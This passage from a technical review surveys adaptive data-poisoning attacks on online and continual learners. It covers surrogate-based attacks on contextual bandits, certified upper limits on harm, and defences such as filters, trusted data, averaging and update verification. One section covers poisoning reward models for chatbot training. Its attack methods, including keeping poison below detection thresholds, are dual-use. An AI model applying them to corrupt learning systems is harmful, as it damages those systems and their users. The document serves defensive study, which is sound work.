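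This attacker needs no model of the learner because it has so much control over the data. Corrupting 80% of the images in the chosen classes did much less damage than corrupting all of them, and stored clean examples from earlier tasks also counteracted the attack. The damage also varied with the learning method. On CIFAR-100, the bait attack cut overall accuracy from 48.8% to 39.9% with Learning without Forgetting, but only from 33.9% to 31.8% with another method, which was less accurate to begin with. The attacker does only general damage, and steering the learner to a chosen target would require some idea of how the learner responds to data.

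### Learning a model during the attack

An attacker can also build its model of the learner during the attack. *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Telikani and Gandomi, 2026) presents one such attack, AdvBandit. It targets contextual bandits, which repeatedly choose among options, such as restaurants to recommend, and learn from the reward. The attacker can slightly alter the features that describe each option. It sees the true features and the bandit's choices, but not the rewards or the bandit's parameters.

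AdvBandit first watches the victim without interfering. It then trains a surrogate to imitate the victim using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what a decision-maker values from its choices. For each attack, it searches for a small change to the features that would make the surrogate choose a bad option. A second learning algorithm adjusts how much weight the search gives to success and to avoiding detection. Because the victim keeps learning, AdvBandit regularly retrains the surrogate on a sliding window of recent choices.

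In tests with 5,000 rounds, AdvBandit typically interfered in 200. On data from the review site Yelp, it succeeded in 79% of attempts against a standard victim and in 53% and 58% against two victims designed to resist attacks. Telikani and Gandomi report that it caused the victims 2.8 times as much loss as earlier attacks did. This comparison probably overstates its advantage, since several of those attacks were designed for linear bandits or for models that don't keep learning.

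Their theory separates two kinds of model error. Some of the surrogate's error comes from limited data, and its effect per attack shrinks as the attacks continue. The rest is misspecification, the part of the victim's behaviour that the surrogate couldn't reproduce with any amount of data. Misspecification adds the same amount to the attacker's bound with every attack. They estimate it at about 0.02, which adds at most 4 to the bound over 200 attacks, compared with about 50 from learning how to weight the search.

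A model error enters AdvBandit's bound only once per attack, whereas Zhang and colleagues' bound multiplies it by nearly 10,000 when γ = 0.99. The difference is largely due to the attackers' different goals. AdvBandit evaluates each change by the victim's next choice and doesn't plan how that change will affect later learning, so errors in its surrogate don't build up over a long plan. They would build up in a far-sighted poisoning attack, but researchers have yet to test a surrogate learned this way in one.

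## How much harm could any adaptive attack do, and what limits it?

A learner that survives every attack tried on it might still fail against a better one. A certificate would rule this out by proving an upper limit on the harm that any attack within stated constraints can do. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) describes how some researchers certify models by interval bound propagation, which carries a range of possible values through training. According to Bose and colleagues, all earlier poisoning certificates concerned attackers who corrupt the data in advance, and theirs is, as far as they know, the first for an attacker who watches the learner and reacts. It holds whether that attacker looks one step ahead, re-plans for every item or follows a learned policy.

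### The certificate

At each step, the attacker sees the learner's parameters and picks an item a from an allowed set. The learner receives that item with probability ε, and otherwise a clean item drawn from P. An outlier filter might define the allowed set, or a rule that scales every input to a fixed range. The attacker faces no penalty for larger changes within the set. The harm ℓ(θ) can be any measure the attacker wants to raise, such as the learner's error. The certificate bounds the average harm over an endless run, without discounting.

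To get a limit, choose any function ψ that assigns a number to every possible θ. Theorem 1 states that

average harm ≤ max over θ and a of { E[ψ(θ′)] − ψ(θ) + ℓ(θ) }

where θ′ is the learner's next set of parameters. In words, the limit is the largest possible sum of the expected one-step increase in ψ and the current harm.

The proof is short. Call the maximum B. At every step, whatever the attacker does, the expected increase in ψ plus the current harm is at most B. When these are added up over T steps, all the values of ψ cancel except the first and the last, so

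total expected harm ≤ T × B + ψ(θ_0) − E[ψ(θ_T)]

Dividing by T gives a bound on the average harm. If ψ never falls below some fixed number, the last two terms can add nothing to this bound in the long run, so the average harm is at most B. Bose and colleagues reach the same result through linear programming duality.

Any ψ gives a valid limit, but a poor choice gives a loose one. A good ψ is high in states that lead to a lot of harm, much like the value function in the Bellman equation. Under certain conditions, the limit from the best ψ equals the harm done by the best attack. Finding the best ψ is therefore as hard as finding the best attack, but the defender can stop at an approximate ψ and still have a proven limit.

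### The certificate for a running mean

This example uses the running mean with η = 0.01, and all values are measured from the true mean. We assume that clean items have a standard deviation of 1, that 5% of items are poisoned (ε = 0.05), and that the attacker can send anything within a radius R = 3 of the true mean. The harm is the squared error θ². The numbers here are this reference's own calculations.

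A simple attack sends 3 every time. This shifts the average item, and so the learner's average estimate, by εR = 0.15. The shift contributes 0.15² = 0.0225 to the harm, and random scatter in the estimate adds about 0.007. The total is 0.0294, compared with 0.0050 when nobody attacks.

For the upper limit, try the quadratic ψ(θ) = Aθ². The expression in the theorem becomes

θ²[1 − Aη(2 − η)] + 2Aη(1 − η)εaθ + Aη²(εa² + 1 − ε)

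Unless A is greater than 1/(η(2 − η)), or about 50, this has no maximum. For larger A, the worst item lies at the edge of the allowed set, on the same side as θ. What remains is a downward parabola in θ, whose highest point is

A²η²(1 − η)²ε²R² / (Aη(2 − η) − 1) + Aη²(εR² + 1 − ε)

The best choice, A ≈ 84, gives a limit of 0.0349.

In this example it is also possible to work out the best attack. The harm is symmetric and grows ever faster with distance from the true mean, so the attacker should always send the edge item on whichever side the estimate already lies. The table compares this attack with the others at three learning rates:

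| Learning rate | No attack | Constant attack | Best possible attack | Limit from a quadratic ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0232 | 0.0232 | 0.0239 |
| 0.01 | 0.0050 | 0.0294 | about 0.030 | 0.0349 |
| 0.1 | 0.0526 | 0.0950 | about 0.11 | 0.124 |

As η shrinks towards zero, the quadratic limit and the harm from the constant attack both approach (εR)². For a very slow learner, then, a planned attack can do almost no more harm than sending the same item every time.

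Even at the higher rates, planning doesn't improve the attack here, because a greedy attacker who maximised only the next squared error would send the same items. Like El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's label-flipping attacker, this one faces no penalty for changes within its limits, so it has no reason to make smaller ones.

At η = 0.01, the limit on harm is about 15% above the harm the best attack does. This gap exists only because the best ψ isn't quadratic, so no better attack can close it.

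### Experiments with the certificate

Bose and colleagues use the certificate to design learners as well as to assess them. They choose the learner's settings to minimise its loss on clean data plus κ times the certificate, where κ sets how much clean performance to give up for security. The defender doesn't know the clean distribution in advance, so they tune the settings on similar distributions and hope that the same settings work on the one the defender faces.

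Their first test estimates a 20-dimensional mean. The defence adds random noise to every update. They tuned the noise's size and shape on 10 distributions and tested the defence on 50 others. They report that training with the defence did significantly better than training without one across a range of learning rates and poisoning levels.

This is hard to reconcile with the paper's own formulas. In the certificate, noise adds a term that can't be negative, and it also raises the loss on clean data, so the best amount of noise should be none. The problem extends beyond quadratic functions. Squared error is convex, so random noise raises it on average, and an attacker who can see the parameters can respond to wherever the noise has moved them. Noise may have made the particular attacker in the simulation less effective, but it should not protect a running mean against the best possible attacker.

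The second test uses linear classifiers to separate pairs of classes from MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10. Bose and colleagues used an image-recognition network to turn each image into features, then reduced these to 30 dimensions. The learner uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yθᵀx), with a regularisation penalty of strength s on large weights. They tuned s and the learning rate on some pairs, such as 4 against 9, and tested those settings on another, such as 1 against 7. The attacker poisoned between 1% and 5% of the items.

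A certificate is harder to compute here because an item that the model already classifies with enough confidence changes the model only through regularisation. Each clean item therefore adds a yes-or-no condition to the maximisation. Bose and colleagues allow values between yes and no, and replace products of unknowns with simpler limits. The resulting certificate is still valid, but looser.

They compared the certificate with three attacks. One takes a single gradient step to find a harmful item, another takes several smaller steps, and the third flips the label of an existing item. The loss under the strongest of these was always below the certificate, as it must be if the proof and the code are right.

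The third test concerns reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. Bose and colleagues trained linear reward models with 30 features from the language model BERT on HelpSteer, a public dataset of answers that people rated for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Both the certificates and the attacks showed that badly chosen settings for the learning rate and regularisation left the learner vulnerable. Choosing these settings therefore affects security, even when the operator chooses them for other reasons.

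None of the three attacks plans ahead. The "several steps" in the second are steps in the search for a single item, not updates of the learner. The true worst case lies between the best attack and the certificate, and the experiments don't show how much of that gap a re-planning attack or a learned policy would close. Planning might matter more here than for a running mean, because an item's effect depends on the current θ and the attacker has 30 directions to choose from. But much of the gap could also come from the relaxations.

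A limit on average harm also allows brief periods of severe harm. By itself, a limit of 0.035 would allow a harm of 3.5 for 1% of the time. Pang and colleagues' attack, which quietly prepares a model and then breaks it in one update, could do serious damage without raising the long-run average much.

### Regularisation and secrecy

In the running-mean example, the harm depends mainly on εR, where ε is the fraction of items that are poisoned and R is how far they can be from the truth. A defence that reduces neither ε nor R has to limit the harm in some other way, which usually has drawbacks.

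Regularisation pulls the estimate towards a fixed point, usually zero. If its strength is s and the true mean is μ, then the worst long-run error, leaving out random scatter, is

(εR + s|μ|) / (1 + s)

This is lower than εR only if the true mean is within εR of zero. With εR = 0.15, regularisation helps a learner under attack if the mean is 0.1 but hurts it if the mean is 1. For classifiers whose inputs all have a length of at most 1, regularisation also keeps the length of θ below 1/s, which limits the hinge loss whatever the attacker does. However, a strongly regularised model may fit clean data badly.

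Hiding the learner's parameters doesn't lower accuracy but may do little to limit harm. In the running-mean example, an attacker who can't see the estimate can do no better than the constant attack, so secrecy reduces the worst harm from about 0.030 to 0.029. At η = 0.1 the reduction is larger, from about 0.11 to 0.095. Secrecy should matter more when the best item depends strongly on the current model, as in logistic regression. Wang and Chaudhuri nevertheless advise against relying on it.

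A defender can also hide which items the learner will use by collecting a larger sample and training on a random part of it. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, prove that this can remove the advantage of an attacker who sees the whole sample before corrupting it. The larger sample may have to grow as a power of the original size, so the defence can leave a great deal of data unused. The theorem also concerns fixed samples, so it doesn't cover what an attacker can learn by watching a learner change over time.

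### Checking the inputs

A filter that rejects unusual items reduces R directly. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) studied several filters for online logistic regression, assuming the attacker knows the filter.

The simplest defense rejects any input whose length exceeds a limit. This provably never stops the attacker from reaching a target model. The number of poisoned items needed grows logarithmically with the required precision, so getting ten times closer always takes about the same number of extra items. A tighter limit slows the attack but also rejects more clean data.

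The strongest filter tested was the Slab defence. It draws a line between the centres of the two classes and rejects any item that lies too far along that line from the centre of its own class. Movement in this direction affects the classifier most, so the filter can limit it tightly without restricting movement in other directions. Attacks failed even when the filter kept 70% to 80% of the clean items. They included one that optimised all its poisoned items together, which was usually the most effective attack against weaker filters, so a good filter can stop even an attacker who plans.

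Wang and colleagues ran further tests in which poisoned items made up 10% of the stream, and counted errors over the whole run. Errors were usually lowest when the filter kept 70% or 90% of the clean items. Stricter filters slowed learning, and looser ones let in too many poisoned items.

The damage also depended on how hard the task was, as two theoretical examples show. Both use the length limit and let the attacker add one poisoned item for every ten clean ones. In the first, each input is +1 or −1 and the label is its sign. The attacker can't cause errors on more than 10% of the clean items. In the second, there are 10,000 features and each clean item contains only one of them. With a probability above 99%, the attacker can cause errors on at least half of the first million clean items. This is possible because the learner gets information about only one feature from each clean item,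 while a single poisoned item can slightly shift what it has learned about all of them.

A filter can also do harm when nobody attacks. Suppose that clean items follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and the filter rejects everything above 3. The filter removes only 5% of clean items, but they are the largest, so the learner's estimate of the mean falls from 1 to 0.84. With 5% of items poisoned, an attacker confined to values between 0 and 3 could move the filtered estimate by only about 0.11, less than the 0.16 error caused by the filter.

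The Slab filter needs clean data to locate the class centres. Without it, the filter has to estimate what is normal from a stream that may already contain poison. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) found that leading defences for regression failed when the attacker kept poisoned points close to the clean ones. It also found that enough of these points made the defence's estimate of normal data useless.

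### Trusted data and averaging

Adding trusted data to each batch reduces ε instead of R. If half of the learner's data comes from a source the attacker can't alter, then in the running-mean example ε falls from 5% to 2.5% and the shift falls from 0.15 to 0.075. Trusted data leaves the attacker with only partial control of each batch, which also weakened Margiotta and colleagues' attack.

In federated learning, a trusted dataset may be the only defence that works at the server. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) studies water plants that jointly train a model to detect anomalies. Most rules for combining the plants' updates failed against poisoned training data, because an update computed correctly from bad data can look normal. The exception, FLTrust, requires the server to have its own clean dataset. Li and colleagues' learned attack was also largely ineffective against a server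 with trusted data.

Such data are expensive to collect and check, and once they are out of date, they limit what the model can learn from honest data as well as what the attacker can do.

Wang and Chaudhuri found that learners were most vulnerable to their attacks when a few items largely determined the model, as when the learning rate fell quickly or only the final model mattered. They therefore recommend methods in which no model depends heavily on a few items, such as using the average of all the models from the second half of the run so far. They conjecture that this would be safer but did not test it.

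The running mean supports this for attackers who can change only a few items. Suppose η = 0.01 and the attacker may add 1 to any 20 items in a stream of 400. Changing the last 20 moves the final estimate by 0.18. If the learner uses the average of its last 200 estimates, the same changes move the result by only 0.01, and even the best-placed 20 changes move it by about 0.085. Against an attacker who poisons 5% of items indefinitely, averaging removes scatter but does not reduce the shift of εR. Averaging also makes the model slower to follow real changes in the stream.

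### When a learner can recover completely

All these defences limit the harm. A stronger guarantee would be that the learner's error still shrinks to zero as clean data accumulate. In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan ask when this is possible for a learner that receives a sequence of tasks, each with its own dataset. For each task, the learner fits the new data with a penalty for moving away from its previous model. The defender chooses how strong that penalty is in each direction.

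They classify attacks by frequency, size and whether they shift the data on average or only add noise. They prove that no choice of penalty can guarantee convergence if the attacker poisons a fixed share of tasks and either shifts the data or adds noise with no firm limit on its size. A steady shift does lasting damage to a running mean, for example, because if 5% of items always lie 3 units to one side, the error stays at 0.15 however long the stream runs. An attacker who steers a learner to a target and holds it there has to keep shifting the data, so the planned attacks in earlier sections belong to this class. The defender can only try to keep the lasting error from such attacks small.

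The learner can converge if the attacker poisons only a fixed number of tasks, even with changes of any size. Hu and Duan propose task-to-task verification for this case. The size of an update alone doesn't reliably reveal poison, because a large update can also come from an unpoisoned task correcting a model that earlier poison had distorted. Their method instead combines the last two updates into a score that cancels out the influence of everything before them. If the score is much higher than its recent average, the learner goes back to the model it had before those two updates.

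For linear regression, with poisoned labels only and a theoretical threshold for the score, they prove that the final error is at most of the order of

K² / (δT)

where K is the number of poisoned tasks, T is the total number of tasks, and δ is the chance of a false alarm that the defender will accept. Twice as many poisoned tasks therefore require a stream four times as long for the same guarantee. A defender who wants fewer false alarms must raise the threshold, which gives the attacker more room below it.

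The method has other drawbacks. It doesn't identify which of the two latest tasks caused the alarm, so a clean task may be lost along with a poisoned one. It also stores about 3p² numbers for a model with p parameters, which is 3 million for a model with 1,000 parameters but more than 10^14 for ResNet-18. Approximations can reduce this to a few numbers per parameter.

Hu and Duan tested the method on image classifiers that learned 100 tasks in sequence, 10 of them poisoned. It detected every attack, both on a pretrained model that updated only its last layer and on a small network trained from scratch. With the defence, the pretrained model's accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked learner. Its accuracy was also fairly stable without the defence, so an operator who watched only accuracy could have missed the attacks. The poisoned tasks came at random, which leaves open how well the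 method would work against an attacker who times and sizes each change to stay below the threshold.

When attacks are frequent, a learner that rejects every suspicious task would soon have none left to learn from. For attacks that add only noise of limited size and zero mean, Hu and Duan instead strengthen the penalty in the directions where noise would do the most damage. In a simplified case, they prove that the error then shrinks in proportion to 1/T, with a better constant than under a standard penalty.

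Hu and Duan also tested iCaRL, a method that stores examples from earlier tasks and mixes them into later training. When attacks were rare, the clean examples kept the model from drifting too far, and iCaRL did better than a learner with only the standard penalty. But it did significantly worse than the penalty-based methods when attacks were frequent. Hu and Duan attribute this to iCaRL having no penalty to restrain the model's most sensitive features.
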